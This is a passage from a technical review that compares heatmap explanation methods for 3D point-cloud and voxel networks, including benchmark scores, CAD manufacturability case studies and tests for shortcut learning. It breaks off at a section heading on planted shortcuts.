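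Faithfulness and randomisation tests also favour different methods. In Bommer and colleagues' climate experiments, LRP, integrated gradients and gradient times input did well on faithfulness and poorly on randomisation, while plain gradients did the reverse. Averaging the two scores would hide this trade-off, so it is better to report them separately and give most weight to the test that matches how people will use the heatmap. If they will use it to choose which material to remove from a part, the matching test is a deletion test with realistic edits.

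### A minimum set for a 3D project

Developers should fix the tests and their settings before seeing any results, since it is easy to find a metric that favours a preferred method. The following set is small enough for most projects:

1. **Check the removed state.** Run the network on an empty grid or a collapsed cloud and record the class probabilities.
2. **Run deletion and preservation tests on at least 50 shapes**, the number that Klein and colleagues used for each score. Use two kinds of removal and compare every map with a random order. With ten steps per curve, this takes about 4,000 runs of the network, as many as four LIME maps.
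3. **Scramble all the weights once.** Compare signed values on filled voxels only, and treat the result as pass or fail. On the intact network, also compare the maps for two different classes or grades.
4. **Make ten harmless changes to each of a few shapes**, including shifts and, for point clouds, new samples of the surface. Record the change in the score beside the change in the map. For LIME, add repeated runs on the unchanged shape.
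5. **Train one network on data with a known answer**, using the same architecture and resolution as the real one. Confirm by substitution that it ignores the irrelevant part before judging the maps.
6. **Edit real parts.** Take the most strongly highlighted feature on about ten parts, remove or fill it in the CAD file and run the network again. Do the same with a feature of similar size that the map leaves blank. If both edits change the score equally, the heatmap should not guide a redesign, whatever its AOPC.

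## How the methods scored in 3D benchmarks

Schönhof and colleagues published their heatmaps without scores. Other researchers have since scored heatmaps of 3D networks, mostly on everyday objects and medical scans. None tested a network that grades CAD parts, and only one benchmark includes all four methods.

### A test that depends on the sign

Tan and Kotthaus compared five methods on a PointNet, using 1,000 test shapes from ModelNet40. For each map, they deleted points in three orders: evidence for the class first, evidence against it first, and at random. They subtracted the curve for random deletion from the other two, correlated the two resulting curves and reversed the sign. A score of 1 means the curves moved in opposite directions, as they should, and −1 means they moved together.

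| Points deleted | LIME | Integrated gradients | KernelSHAP | Plain gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.622 | 0.484 | −0.205 | −0.574 | −0.741 |
| 30% | 0.531 | 0.366 | −0.257 | −0.569 | −0.695 |
| 50% | 0.372 | 0.236 | −0.256 | −0.672 | −0.623 |

A method can get a negative score even when it finds influential points. In a basic PointNet, only critical points have a gradient, and deleting them tends to lower the network's score whether the gradient is positive or negative. If both curves fall by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 relative to the random curve, their correlation is 1 and the method scores −1. The negative scores show that the sign of a gradient does not separate helpful points from harmful ones.

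One reason to expect this is geometric. Tan and Kotthaus add up a point's three coordinate values. If they did the same with gradients, the sum would describe how the score changes when the point moves along the diagonal between the three axes. That sum would change if the part were rotated, and it has little to do with whether the point's presence helps. The squared maps of Schönhof and colleagues have no negative values, so this test could not score them.

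The correlation also ignores the size of the effects. A map whose "negative" points raise the score by 0.001 per step can have as high a correlation as one whose points raise it by 0.1.

The test favoured LIME because it deletes clusters of points, and LIME learns its coefficients the same way. KernelSHAP had the same advantage but did not score well. It works like LIME but weights the samples differently, and Tan and Kotthaus attribute the result to its weights, which favour samples with only one cluster left. Their changes to LIME for point clouds mattered much less than the choice of method, since the unmodified image version already scored 0.598 at 15%.

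### Dropping curves on three point networks

Tayyub and colleagues compared their piecewise version of Grad-CAM with plain gradients and the importance scores of Zheng and colleagues. They trained PointNet, PointNet++ and DGCNN on 16 categories of everyday objects and on mechanical flanges with four or eight holes. They then moved points to the centre of the cloud, starting with either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked, and measured the area under the accuracy curve. A good map gives a low area when the highest-ranked points move first and a high area when the lowest-ranked points move first.

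| Method | Order | PointNet | PointNet++ | DGCNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | highest first | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| | lowest first | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Zheng and colleagues' scores | highest first | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| | lowest first | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Piecewise Grad-CAM | highest first | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| | lowest first | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

On PointNet, the piecewise method performed best by a wide margin. With plain gradients, deleting the highest-ranked points first had almost the same effect as deleting the lowest-ranked points first. Zheng and colleagues had reported much larger performance drops with their importance scores, but they recomputed the map during the deletions, whereas Tayyub and colleagues computed each map once. The data sets also differ, but the gap is consistent with the earlier suspicion that recomputing the map makes a method look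 better than it is.

The piecewise method recomputes importance in advance, so its map includes points that become important only after others are removed. This helps in choosing which points to delete, but it also means the comparison does not isolate the effect of Grad-CAM, since plain gradients combined over the same rounds might have improved too.

The results differ for PointNet++, where the gap between the two orders is 0.25 for plain gradients and 0.17 for the piecewise method, because gradients were much better at finding points the network didn't need. The "highest first" rows alone don't show this advantage.

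Tayyub and colleagues tested whether people could tell which class a map explained. They placed two objects, such as an aeroplane and a car, in one point cloud and computed maps for one of them. Participants picked the right object in 72% of cases with the piecewise maps, 51% with plain gradients and 44% with Zheng and colleagues' scores. Guessing would give 50%. The piecewise maps therefore differed visibly between the two classes, which not every method achieves. But the researchers asked participants which object showed the better separation of segments, and that wording favours smooth maps that colour whole parts.

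### Overlap with the object

*SE3D* measures how well a heat map overlaps the object. The benchmark marks every voxel whose heat value is above a threshold, compares the marked voxels with the filled ones, and uses the threshold that gives the best F1 score, which combines precision (the share of marked voxels that belong to the object) and recall (the share of the object that is marked). One of its networks distinguishes chairs from tables on a grid with 32 voxels per edge, with 98.9% accuracy.

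Grad-CAM's best F1 was 0.18, with a precision of 0.11 and a recall of 0.59. A variant, Grad-CAM++, also reached 0.18, with a precision of 0.09 and a recall of 1.00. Marking every voxel in a grid that is 9% filled gives roughly the same F1, so by this measure Grad-CAM located the object no better than that.

Much of that failure comes from low resolution. A tabletop one voxel thick that crosses a Grad-CAM cell of 8 × 8 × 8 voxels fills 64 of the cell's 512 voxels. A map that marked exactly the cells containing the tabletop would therefore have a precision of 0.125 and an F1 of 0.22. F1 depends on how thin the objects are compared with the cells, and voxelised surfaces are very thin. This weakens the contrast *SE3D* draws between its low scores and much better ones on photographs, even if F1 does not depend on the number of dimensions, as the paper argues.

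On the benchmark's scanned chairs and tables, a box drawn around the main highlighted region matched the object's box in 39% of cases for Grad-CAM and 0% for HiResCAM. Differences between the methods don't easily explain this gap, because the benchmark's networks end in an average over all positions followed by one dense layer, and Draelos and Carin showed that the two methods give identical maps for that design. The cause is probably an implementation detail, such as a pooling layer between the chosen feature maps and the final average. Smaller gaps in the same table may also come from implementation details.

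The benchmark also includes two methods designed for 3D networks, Saliency Tubes and Respond-CAM. According to its text, both gave consistently better results, but the results table supports this only for Saliency Tubes. On the chairs and tables, Saliency Tubes reached an F1 of 0.30. Respond-CAM reached 0.18, the same as Grad-CAM, and did worse than Grad-CAM on the box test.

The more informative test puts two objects side by side, only one of which determines the label. The network distinguished aeroplanes from benches with 96.7% accuracy. Grad-CAM placed 75% of its heat in the correct half, HiResCAM 71% and Respond-CAM 79%, compared with 50% for a uniform map. Not all of the heat in the other half is error, because cells near the border respond to voxels on both sides and interpolation spreads their heat further. The network may also use the second object a little, which its high accuracy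 does not rule out.

Overlap can therefore reveal heat in places unrelated to the label, but it can't identify which part of the object the network used, as in the earlier backrest example.

### LATEC: all four methods, on medical volumes

LATEC, Klein and colleagues' benchmark, is the largest of these comparisons. It tests PointNet, DGCNN and a transformer on point clouds from ModelNet40, ShapeNet and a face data set. For volumes, it tests two convolutional networks and a transformer on medical scans of adrenal glands, other organs and blood vessels. For each metric, the researchers combined the results from all data sets and networks and ranked the methods. The table shows the average rank over eleven faithfulness metrics and six stability metrics. A lower rank is better, and a method ranked at random would average 7.5 on point clouds and 9 on volumes.

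| Method | Points: faithfulness (of 14) | Points: stability | Volumes: faithfulness (of 17) | Volumes: stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 7.9 | 6.7 | 10.2 | 5.7 |
| LRP | 9.4 | 5.7 | 13.0 | 11.3 |
| Grad-CAM | not tested | not tested | 12.8 | 9.8 |
| LIME | 5.2 | 13.2 | 8.8 | 12.3 |
| Gradient times input | 6.7 | 8.8 | 5.8 | 10.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 7.5 | 7.3 | 8.6 | 6.8 |

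On point clouds, LIME had the best average faithfulness of the 14 methods and the worst average stability, coming last on five of the six stability metrics. Some of this instability comes from LIME's random sampling. On IROF, a faithfulness metric that removes whole segments as LIME does, LIME ranked only sixth and plain gradients ranked first. LIME's high average faithfulness therefore does not seem to come from metrics that resemble it.

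LRP ranked seven places below gradient times input in faithfulness on volumes. The two methods coincide under LRP's basic rule, but they differ here because Klein and colleagues used other rules. LRP's low rank therefore applies to those rules on these networks and is little evidence about LRP with the basic rule.

Averages also hide large differences between metrics. LRP's six stability ranks on volumes are 1, 2, 14, 17, 17 and 17. It ranks first and second on metrics that measure the absolute change in the map, and last on three that measure the change relative to the map's own values. LRP tends to concentrate relevance on very few inputs, so most values are close to zero and even a tiny shift is large in relative terms.

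Another problem with the volume ranks for faithfulness is that three of the eleven metrics, all based on correlations, rank the 17 methods in exactly the same order. From third place to sixteenth, this order almost perfectly matches the row order of the published table. Real measurements are unlikely to produce such a match. It is more likely that these metrics produced ties or no valid values, and the software then ranked the methods in the order it stored them.

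Averaging only the other eight metrics changes the result:

| Method | All eleven metrics | Without the three |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| LIME | 8.8 | 11.0 |
| Plain gradients | 10.2 | 12.1 |
| LRP | 13.0 | 12.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 12.8 | 14.6 |

Grad-CAM then falls behind LRP, and all four methods do worse than a random ranking. Klein and colleagues advise against using the Grad-CAM family for volumes anyway, because its maps were much blockier on volumes than on images.

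They mainly recommend expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines taken from the data. They write that it consistently ranks among the top methods for faithfulness and stability, but on point clouds its averages are 8.0 and 7.5, in the middle of the field. For work with point clouds, the point-cloud columns are a better guide than the general claim.

### The January 2026 benchmark and its two winners

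*A Cross-Domain Benchmark of Intrinsic and Post Hoc Explainability*, published in January 2026, uses chest CT scans, ModelNet40 voxels with VoxNet, and ScanObjectNN point clouds of scanned indoor objects with PointNet++. It compares plain gradients, integrated gradients, Grad-CAM, occlusion and the built-in attention maps of another network. It does not include LRP, and it leaves out LIME because of its computing time and because it explains the network through a surrogate.

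Its text contradicts itself about the winner. The results section puts Grad-CAM first in the deletion test on every data set and occlusion last. The discussion puts integrated gradients and occlusion first. The abstract gives a third version, in which Grad-CAM and built-in attention did best on CT scans and gradient-based methods did best on the other two. The published averages are:

| Method | Deletion: CT | Deletion: voxels | Deletion: points | Preservation: CT | Preservation: voxels | Preservation: points |
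|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.617 | 0.687 | 0.628 | 0.777 | 0.741 | 0.103 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.689 | 0.755 | 0.633 | 0.571 | 0.684 | 0.103 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.521 | 0.418 | 0.622 | 0.511 | 0.473 | 0.101 |
| Occlusion | 0.662 | 0.738 | 0.593 | 0.673 | 0.846 | 0.104 |

Higher scores are better in every column. Integrated gradients score highest in all three deletion tests, and Grad-CAM does not score highest in any column. The table and the results section give different scores for CT scans, and the significance tests support the table. They show a large difference between built-in attention and the other methods on these scans, which fits the table's scores of 0.237 for attention and 0.521 for Grad-CAM but not the results section's 0.42 and 0.48.

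Only the voxel data produced a clear ranking of the four methods in the table. On CT scans, the differences between methods were mostly not significant, and on point clouds all four scored almost the same in both tests. On point clouds, an area of about 0.10 in the preservation test suggests that PointNet++ recognised almost nothing until nearly all the points were restored, whichever method ranked them. The benchmark sets missing points to zero, which puts them all at the centre of the cloud. It also doesn't test a random ranking, which might have scored the same as the four methods.

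Even the clear result on voxels may reflect how the test works more than how good the maps are. The test removes a share of all voxels, including empty ones, starting with, for example, the top 10%. Integrated gradients with an empty baseline give every empty voxel a value of zero, so the filled voxels with positive values are removed first. Grad-CAM also highlights the space around the object, so its top-ranked voxels can include empty ones. On ModelNet40, the voxels in its highlighted region outnumbered the filled voxels by almost 22 to 1 on average, which is possible only if many of the shapes fill less than 5% of the grid.

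Because so few voxels are filled, the first deletion step can remove all the positive evidence in an integrated-gradients map, while Grad-CAM's first step mostly removes empty voxels. A map that copied the voxel grid would erase the whole object at once and get an excellent score without using the network. Ranking only the filled voxels would remove this advantage. Consistent with this, the lead of integrated gradients over Grad-CAM shrinks from 0.337 on voxels to 0.011 on point clouds, which have no empty inputs.

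The sample size is also uncertain. The benchmark description lists at most five shapes per class and about 200 per data set, but five per class gives only 20 CT scans. The published effect sizes imply, under the usual formula, about 30 maps per method for CT and about 490 for ModelNet40.

### Later results from 2026

Two newer studies compare explanations on networks related to PointNet. *VGER* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses data from event cameras, which record each change in brightness as a point with two image coordinates and a time. It adapts the importance formula of Zheng and colleagues to these points and combines it with the rise in the loss when all the points in a small block move to the centre.

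They did not test LRP, Grad-CAM or LIME. The table averages the area under the accuracy curve over three data sets and three networks:

| Ranking | Highest first (lower is better) | Lowest first (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.498 | 0.498 |
| Gradient-based | 0.437 | 0.493 |
| Gradient and block removal combined | 0.384 | 0.540 |

The combined ranking beat the gradient-based one at finding both important and unimportant points in all nine settings. The gradient-based ranking found important points but was no better than a random ranking at finding unimportant ones. Both the combined and gradient-based rankings use the true label, so the gains would not carry over directly to shapes whose class is unknown.

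In *XSPLAIN*, Galus, Farganus and colleagues (2026) asked 51 people which explanation they preferred. Their network classifies objects made of 3D Gaussian splats, small blurred ellipsoids that together reproduce a scanned scene, and explains each prediction by showing similar regions of training examples. Participants chose these explanations as the best 48.4% of the time, significantly more often than the alternatives. This measures preference rather than accuracy, and Draelos and Carin's workers had preferred the less accurate of two heatmaps.

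### Where the rankings agree, and why they differ

Integrated gradients did better than plain gradients in the deletion tests of Tan and Kotthaus and of the January 2026 benchmark, though the margin on the scanned point clouds was below 0.01. LATEC's deletion metrics for point clouds gave mixed results. On IROF, for example, plain gradients rank first and integrated gradients eighth. In the January benchmark's preservation tests, plain gradients did better than integrated gradients on CT scans and voxels. The choice of map may therefore depend on whether the user wants to find the parts of the input that are necessary for the prediction or those that are sufficient for it.

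Grad-CAM did poorly in all three benchmarks that tested it on grids. This is at least partly because the cells of its feature maps are coarse, and weighting the maps differently cannot make them finer. It did better on point clouds, especially in the piecewise version. LIME was more faithful than plain gradients in both point-cloud comparisons that included it, but its maps change from run to run.

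Guided backpropagation ranked very differently in two benchmarks that both used PointNet and ModelNet40. It came last of five methods in Tan and Kotthaus's test at 15% and 30% of points, but second of 14 for faithfulness on point clouds in LATEC. A map with wrong signs scores poorly in Tan and Kotthaus's test, while most of LATEC's metrics mainly measure whether the important points rank high.

The same method name can also refer to different computations. In LATEC, "LRP" refers to three propagation rules, and "Grad-CAM" on point clouds can mean one pass with interpolation or many passes with points removed. A published rank applies to a CAD project only if the project uses the same version of the method, and even then the network and data will differ.

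The benchmarks have a larger gap for mechanical parts because their deletion tests remove material or points but never fill a hole. A map that correctly marks a hole therefore does not score higher for it, and *SE3D* would even count the highlighting inside the hole as an error.

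## Cases in which heatmaps were used to check a 3D network

Benchmarks compare heatmaps across hundreds of shapes, while developers usually look at a few and decide whether their network relies on the right geometry. They can test that judgement by changing the geometry and running the network again, but few published cases include this step.

### NeuroCAD: twelve pictures without a test

According to Fraunhofer IPA's *Automatic Component Analysis with NeuroCAD*, less than 15% of assembly work is automated, mainly because parts are hard to separate from one another. If engineers notice the problem only in production, changing the part is expensive. The institute developed NeuroCAD, which contains Schönhof and colleagues' grading networks, to find such problems while the part is still a CAD model.

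Schönhof and colleagues first trained the networks on 10,000 models from ABC, a public collection of CAD models, and then on about 200 parts that experts had rated. The experts used 11 grades, so each grade had only about 18 parts on average, which makes accidental patterns in the data a real risk.

Gripping depends on the surfaces a gripper can hold, orienting depends on features that distinguish one side of the part from another, and separating depends on how copies of the part catch on each other. A hook on one copy can catch in an opening on another, so a correct heatmap for separation could highlight both the hook and the opening.

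For the LIME maps, Schönhof and colleagues divided the point cloud with a uniform grid. They write that the twelve maps still need to be interpreted, and they do not report editing the part and grading it again, for example after removing a highlighted flange. Their study shows that all four methods can run on such networks, but not that the networks learned the three tasks.

### Flanges with four or eight holes

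Tayyub and colleagues trained their three point networks to distinguish flanges with four holes (157 files) from flanges with eight (280 files). The heatmaps for PointNet and DGCNN highlighted the areas around the holes. On eight-hole flanges, DGCNN's heatmaps consistently marked only five of the holes, which they consider sensible because five holes are enough to rule out a four-hole flange. On a four-hole flange, PointNet++'s heatmap instead highlighted the solid spaces between the holes, which they call clearly incorrect.

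Both judgements are less certain than they look. If the holes are evenly spaced, neighbouring holes are 90° apart on one type and 45° apart on the other, so a network needs only two adjacent holes to distinguish the types, not five.

The spaces between the holes are also good evidence. If a four-hole and an eight-hole flange have their holes on the same circle and are overlaid so that four holes coincide, they differ only between those holes, where the first is solid and the second has four more holes. PointNet++ highlighted exactly this region. It may have encoded the absence of holes, much as Hesse and colleagues found that image networks encode absences.

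The heatmaps cannot show which rule a network follows. The three rules below all classify the original flanges correctly, but they disagree on edited ones:

| Flange | "Eight" if at least five holes | "Eight" if any two holes are 45° apart | "Eight" if no two neighbours are 90° or more apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, eight holes | eight | eight | eight |
| Original, four holes | four | four | four |
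| Eight holes, one filled | eight | eight | four |
| Eight holes, four adjacent ones filled | four | eight | four |

Two edits are therefore enough to distinguish the three rules, but Tayyub and colleagues do not report any edited flanges. Xing and Lagniez's search for minimal sufficient sets could also show how many holes a network needs to keep its prediction.

Whether each of these rules performs the intended task depends on how people use the network. A machine that only sorts these two types can use any of the three. An inspection system that must detect a missing hole needs the third, because the first two still classify a seven-hole flange as "eight". The third rule relies on the spaces between holes, which Tayyub and colleagues consider incorrect evidence.

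The maps also have weaknesses. DGCNN's maps may have left the three holes unmarked because those holes are redundant, not because the network ignores them. For PointNet++, the later rounds of the piecewise method explain a flange by a clump of points at its centre, where a flange usually has an open bore.

Tayyub and colleagues also found that DGCNN's maps of chairs highlighted the backrest, while those of PointNet and PointNet++ highlighted the seat. They suggest that this focus on the backrest explains DGCNN's higher accuracy, because the backrest helps to distinguish chairs from similar furniture such as sofas. However, they used the ShapeNet-Part data set, whose 16 categories do not include sofas.

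### Misread bathtubs and flower pots

Heatmaps can also help explain errors. Tan and Kotthaus applied LIME to ModelNet40 shapes that their PointNet had misclassified. On two bathtubs, the tap contributed most to the wrong class. They believe this is because very few bathtubs in the training data have taps. On flower pots that the network had classified as plants, the plant contributed most to that class and the pot had negative values.

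The second case exposed a problem with the labels, because a pot with a plant in it could reasonably belong to either class. Tan and Kotthaus recommend avoiding such ambiguous labels. A developer who had seen only the error rate might have tried to improve the network instead of the labels.

However, the meaning of the pot's negative values is unclear. According to the caption, all values refer to the predicted class, "plant". If so, the network sensibly treated the pot as evidence against a plant. According to the text, the pot counted against the true class, "flower pot", which would mean the network treated a pot as evidence against a flower pot. Tan's 2025 thesis repeats both statements. To know whether the network has a fault, a developer would have to recompute the maps with the class stated.

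Tan and Kotthaus write that misdirected attention caused most of the errors, but they show only a few examples. At 89.2% accuracy, their network would misclassify about 108 of every 1,000 shapes. Every map has a highest-ranked region, so finding one on a misclassified shape does not prove that the region caused the error.

Two checks would test the explanation for the bathtubs, but Tan and Kotthaus report neither. One is to delete the tap and see whether the network then recognises the bathtub. The other is to compute LIME maps for correctly classified bathtubs with taps. If the tap also counts against "bathtub" in those maps, the network has a general problem with taps.

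### Drilled holes with known rules

For most parts, nobody can write down exactly which features determine the label. Balu, Ghadai and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Localized Geometric Features Using 3D-CNN*, avoided this problem by generating the labels from four rules for drilled holes:

- A hole that ends inside the part must be less than five times as deep as it is wide.
- A hole that goes all the way through must be less than ten times as deep as it is wide.
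- The material around a hole must be at least half as thick as the hole's diameter.
- The material below a hole must be more than half as thick as the hole's diameter.

The training and validation set consisted of 9,531 generated models, all cubes with 5-inch edges and a single hole. A network with an input grid of 64 voxels per edge was trained to classify whether a drill could make the hole.

They show Grad-CAM maps for eight parts, all of which the network classified correctly. The most convincing example is a part with two holes, only one of which breaks a rule, because a map that merely marked holes would highlight both. *A Machine-Learning Framework for Design for Manufacturability* (2017), another report on this network, describes such a map, which highlights the hole that cannot be drilled.

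The location of the heat still does not show which rule the hole broke, because a hole that is too deep and one that is too close to an edge would both light up in the same place. The researchers supplied the reasons printed beside the maps, and they reversed the depth rule in two of the eight. One gives a depth below five diameters as the reason a hole cannot be drilled, and the other gives a depth above five diameters as the reason two holes can be.

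The accuracy figures reveal more about what the networks learned. Balu and colleagues tested three versions on two sets of new parts. One set contains single holes like those in the training data, and the other contains parts with two holes, L-shaped blocks and cylinders. The table shows how many parts of each kind the networks classified correctly:

| Network input | Similar parts: drillable (of 408) | Similar parts: not drillable (of 266) | Different parts: drillable (of 726) | Different parts: not drillable (of 723) |
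|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voxels only | 391 | 90 | 500 | 422 |
| Voxels and surface directions, separate | 334 | 201 | 356 | 601 |
| Voxels and surface directions, merged | 405 | 131 | 370 | 582 |

The published table appears to swap the names of the two kinds of error. This report swaps them back, because otherwise the counts don't give the stated 408 drillable parts for every network.

The holes in the similar parts are 1.1 to 1.5 inches wide. In a 5-inch cube, such a hole can be at most about 4.5 times as deep as it is wide, so it always satisfies the depth rules. The 266 parts that cannot be drilled must therefore have too little material beside or below the hole. The network that received only voxels recognised 34% of them and the merged version recognised 49%, so neither had reliably learned the rules about material thickness. The version with separate surface directions recognised 76%,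 but it also rejected 74 drillable parts.

A shortcut that ignores depth could explain part of this result. The training holes combined ten diameters, from 0.1 to 1.0 inches, with ten depths, from 0.5 to 5.0 inches. Half of the 100 combinations satisfy the depth rules. Calling every hole wider than half an inch drillable gives the right answer for 80 of the 100. This shortcut would accept every hole on the similar test parts.

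This guess does not fully explain the networks' predictions, since they rejected some wide holes. But a Grad-CAM map would highlight the hole whether the network used its diameter alone or compared its diameter with its depth. One could distinguish these cases by keeping the diameter fixed and making the hole deeper in small steps. If the network compares diameter with depth, its prediction should change when the depth reaches five diameters. One could test the rule about edges by moving the hole sideways without changing its size. Balu and colleagues do not report either test.

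The eight examples also make the network look more accurate than it is. Six of them have two holes or an unfamiliar outer shape, like the parts in the second test set. The best accuracy on that set was 66%, and at that rate the chance that six randomly chosen parts would all be classified correctly is about 8%.

### Machining cost: testing predictions with edited parts

Yoo and Kang went further and edited the geometry. They collected 1,006 machined parts in 34 categories from an online catalogue and trained a network to predict their prices, which they used as a substitute for manufacturing cost. The network received a grid with 32 voxels per edge, the material and the volume. The table shows its average percentage error on the test parts with different inputs:

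| Input | Average error |
|---|---|
| Material and volume | 48.1% |
| Voxels only | 42.8% |
| Voxels and material | 21.3% |
| Voxels, material and volume | 8.8% |

The shape matters, because adding the voxels to the other two inputs reduces the error from 48.1% to 8.8%. The heatmap could not have shown this because, as with the chicken fillets, it covers only one of the inputs.

Grad-CAM highlighted the teeth and holes of a gear and the area around the hole of a shaft holder, but the result depended strongly on the layer. Maps from the first pooling layer clearly showed holes, edges and teeth, while maps from the last convolutional layer did not properly mark the features that Yoo and Kang considered important. Choosing a layer because its map looks right makes the map weaker evidence, since early filters tend to respond to edges on any part, regardless of the part's cost.

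They also built a simple CAD model for each of several machining features, such as pockets, slots and holes, and reported that the maps marked the features accurately. This test has the same weakness. A simple block with one slot has few other details, so an edge detector would also find it.

Even a correct highlight on the gear teeth would have two possible explanations. The network may have learned that teeth are expensive to cut, or it may have learned to associate the shape of a gear with a typical price. The heatmap would help a designer reduce the cost of a particular gear only in the first case.

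The edited parts help separate these explanations, because the type of part stays the same. In one series, Yoo and Kang made a pocket 10, 20 and 30 mm deep. The predicted cost rose with depth, as it should, because the cutting tool vibrates more in a deep pocket. The heatmap also became more concentrated on the pocket's floor. In the other series, they gave the corners radii of 3, 8 and 13 mm. The predicted cost was higher for smaller radii, which require a thinner and slower tool, and the heatmap highlighted the corners.

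Volume is unlikely to explain these results. Deepening a pocket or sharpening its inner corners removes material, and a smaller volume would normally suggest a cheaper part. The predicted cost rose anyway, so the network probably responded to the shape.

These edits are good evidence that the network's predictions respond correctly to two features, but weaker evidence for the heatmaps, because Yoo and Kang chose features that machinists already know to be expensive. They did not test whether editing an area that the map left blank changed the predicted cost less, as it should. They also had no real prices for the edited parts, so the test confirms the direction of the change but not its size. They plan to use machining simulations and interviews with experts to check whether the highlighted features really affect the cost.

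### Moving the most important point

Tan used heatmaps to choose what to change in the input, whereas the researchers in the cost study chose this themselves. The experiment used ModelNet40 shapes that a PointNet had classified correctly. For each shape, Tan computed a heatmap with integrated gradients and moved the point with the highest value to try to change the predicted class. Moving this single point changed the class for 98.7% of the shapes, compared with 82.5% when Tan selected the point with plain gradients and 83.4% with guided backpropagation.

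The high success rate alone does not prove that the map found the most important point. The points moved about 0.85 units on average, in a space that runs from −1 to 1 along each axis. Any point moved that far from the surface could supply new maxima in PointNet's pooling, even if it was not critical before. Tan did not test randomly chosen points, so the relevant evidence is the 16-percentage-point advantage of integrated gradients over plain gradients.

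The same attack succeeded on 99.1% of shapes with PointNet++, but it moved the point about 16 units, far outside the object. This shows that the network is vulnerable to distant stray points and reveals little about which parts of the shape it normally uses. This vulnerability could still matter to a company that grades scanned parts, since scans can contain stray points.

Tan also replaced PointNet's max pooling with other kinds. With average pooling, the attack succeeded on only 44.8% of shapes, while the network's accuracy fell from 87.1% to 83.8%. Average pooling also spread the attribution over more points, which suggests that a heatmap concentrated on a few points can be a sign that a network is vulnerable to attack. But median pooling spread the attribution about as widely and reduced the attack's success to 0.9%, so concentration does not fully explain the vulnerability.

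*Explaining 3D Point Cloud Semantic Segmentation Models Through Adversarial Attacks* extends a related attack by Tan to networks that assign a class to every point in a scene. The extended attack moves important points to make the network less confident about all the points of a chosen class.

### Whether point networks learn contours

Tan argues that PointNet learns the overall outline of a shape, even if moving one point can change its prediction. The evidence comes from the network's internal activations instead of heatmaps.

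Tan first compared the activations for pairs of shapes, layer by layer. In two layers of the alignment sub-networks, shapes from the same class had much more similar activations than shapes from different classes. Tan then generated artificial point clouds that PointNet assigned to a class with very high confidence. Some looked like real objects and others had no recognisable outline. In the same two layers, the realistic clouds had activations more similar to those of real objects.

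As a further test, Tan generated new point clouds whose activations in the selected layers had to match the average for real objects of a class. The clouds had recognisable outlines, and their average distance from real objects was 0.081, compared with 0.209 without matching. Each cloud started from an average of real objects, which supplied some of the outline, but clouds generated without matching became nearly spherical.

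These results suggest that the layers contain information about outlines, but not that the classification depends on it. PointNet also classified the shapeless clouds with very high confidence, so a realistic outline is not necessary for its prediction. Because most points in these clouds lie close to the centre, the layers may respond partly to how widely the points are spread. Tan found the effect only in PointNet and PointNet++.

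### Railway scans: shape or position

In *Exploring explainability and robustness of point cloud segmentation deep learning model*, Verburg (2022) examined a PointNet++ that labels the components of catenary arches, the structures that hold the overhead wires, in railway scans. Verburg altered the geometry of the scans and found, without using a heatmap, that the network relied mainly on an object's position. Changing the object's shape had no significant effect on performance.

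A heatmap could easily have missed this, because a highlight on the correct component would have looked the same whether the network recognised the component's shape or its position. Using position may be acceptable if all the arches have the same layout, but the network could fail on a line where the components are arranged differently.

In *Enhancing explainability of deep learning models for point cloud analysis*, Matrone, Paolanti and colleagues (2024) object that Verburg's method depends on replacing specific parts and is hard to apply to other networks. This matters less to a company checking one network on its own parts, because its engineers know which features to replace.

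*LUDO* (2024) describes a more general procedure that builds the heatmap by editing the input. Its network reconstructs deformable objects, including their internal structures, from a point cloud. For every point, the method removes a circular patch around it, runs the network again and uses the measured change in the reconstruction as the point's heatmap value. These values depend on the radius of the patch, and the method can miss redundant evidence, as can other methods that remove one piece at a time.

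## How far a heatmap can show that a network learned the wrong thing

The railway study used edited scans, not a heatmap, to show that a network relied on position. The idea that heatmaps can expose such faults comes mostly from work on photographs, and two early examples strongly supported it.

### The horse and the husky

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of image model. Both were trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs, and both were good at recognising horses. LRP maps for the neural network highlighted the horse and rider, but those for the Fisher vector classifier highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source.

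The researchers then edited the pictures and confirmed that the older model relied on the tag, as the heatmap had suggested. Cutting out the tag greatly lowered the older model's "horse" score but barely affected the neural network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the older model's answer from "car" to "horse".

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts the story of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand human language but was responding to his questioners' facial expressions.

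Checking thousands of heatmaps by eye takes too long, so Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped them automatically. Their method, spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), computes the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the similarity between each pair of maps. The position of a large gap between successive eigenvalues suggests how many groups there are. The older model's horse maps formed four groups: horse and rider, the tag in upright pictures, the tag in wide pictures, and hurdles or other riding equipment.

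SpRAy also found a fault in the neural network that people had missed when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes. The network partly recognised aeroplanes by the padding added to make the pictures square. Software that centres, scales or pads CAD parts can leave similar traces.

The second example tested whether people notice a shortcut. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a poor classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students, all with some training in machine learning, ten of its predictions. Two were wrong: a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students then saw the same pictures with LIME explanations:

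| | Before LIME | After LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the experiment had no comparison group that looked at the pictures a second time without heatmaps. The two errors already pointed to snow, which is easy to recognise as irrelevant to the species, but a fillet or a hole in a CAD part may be either a shortcut or a good reason for the grade.

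### Planted shortcuts

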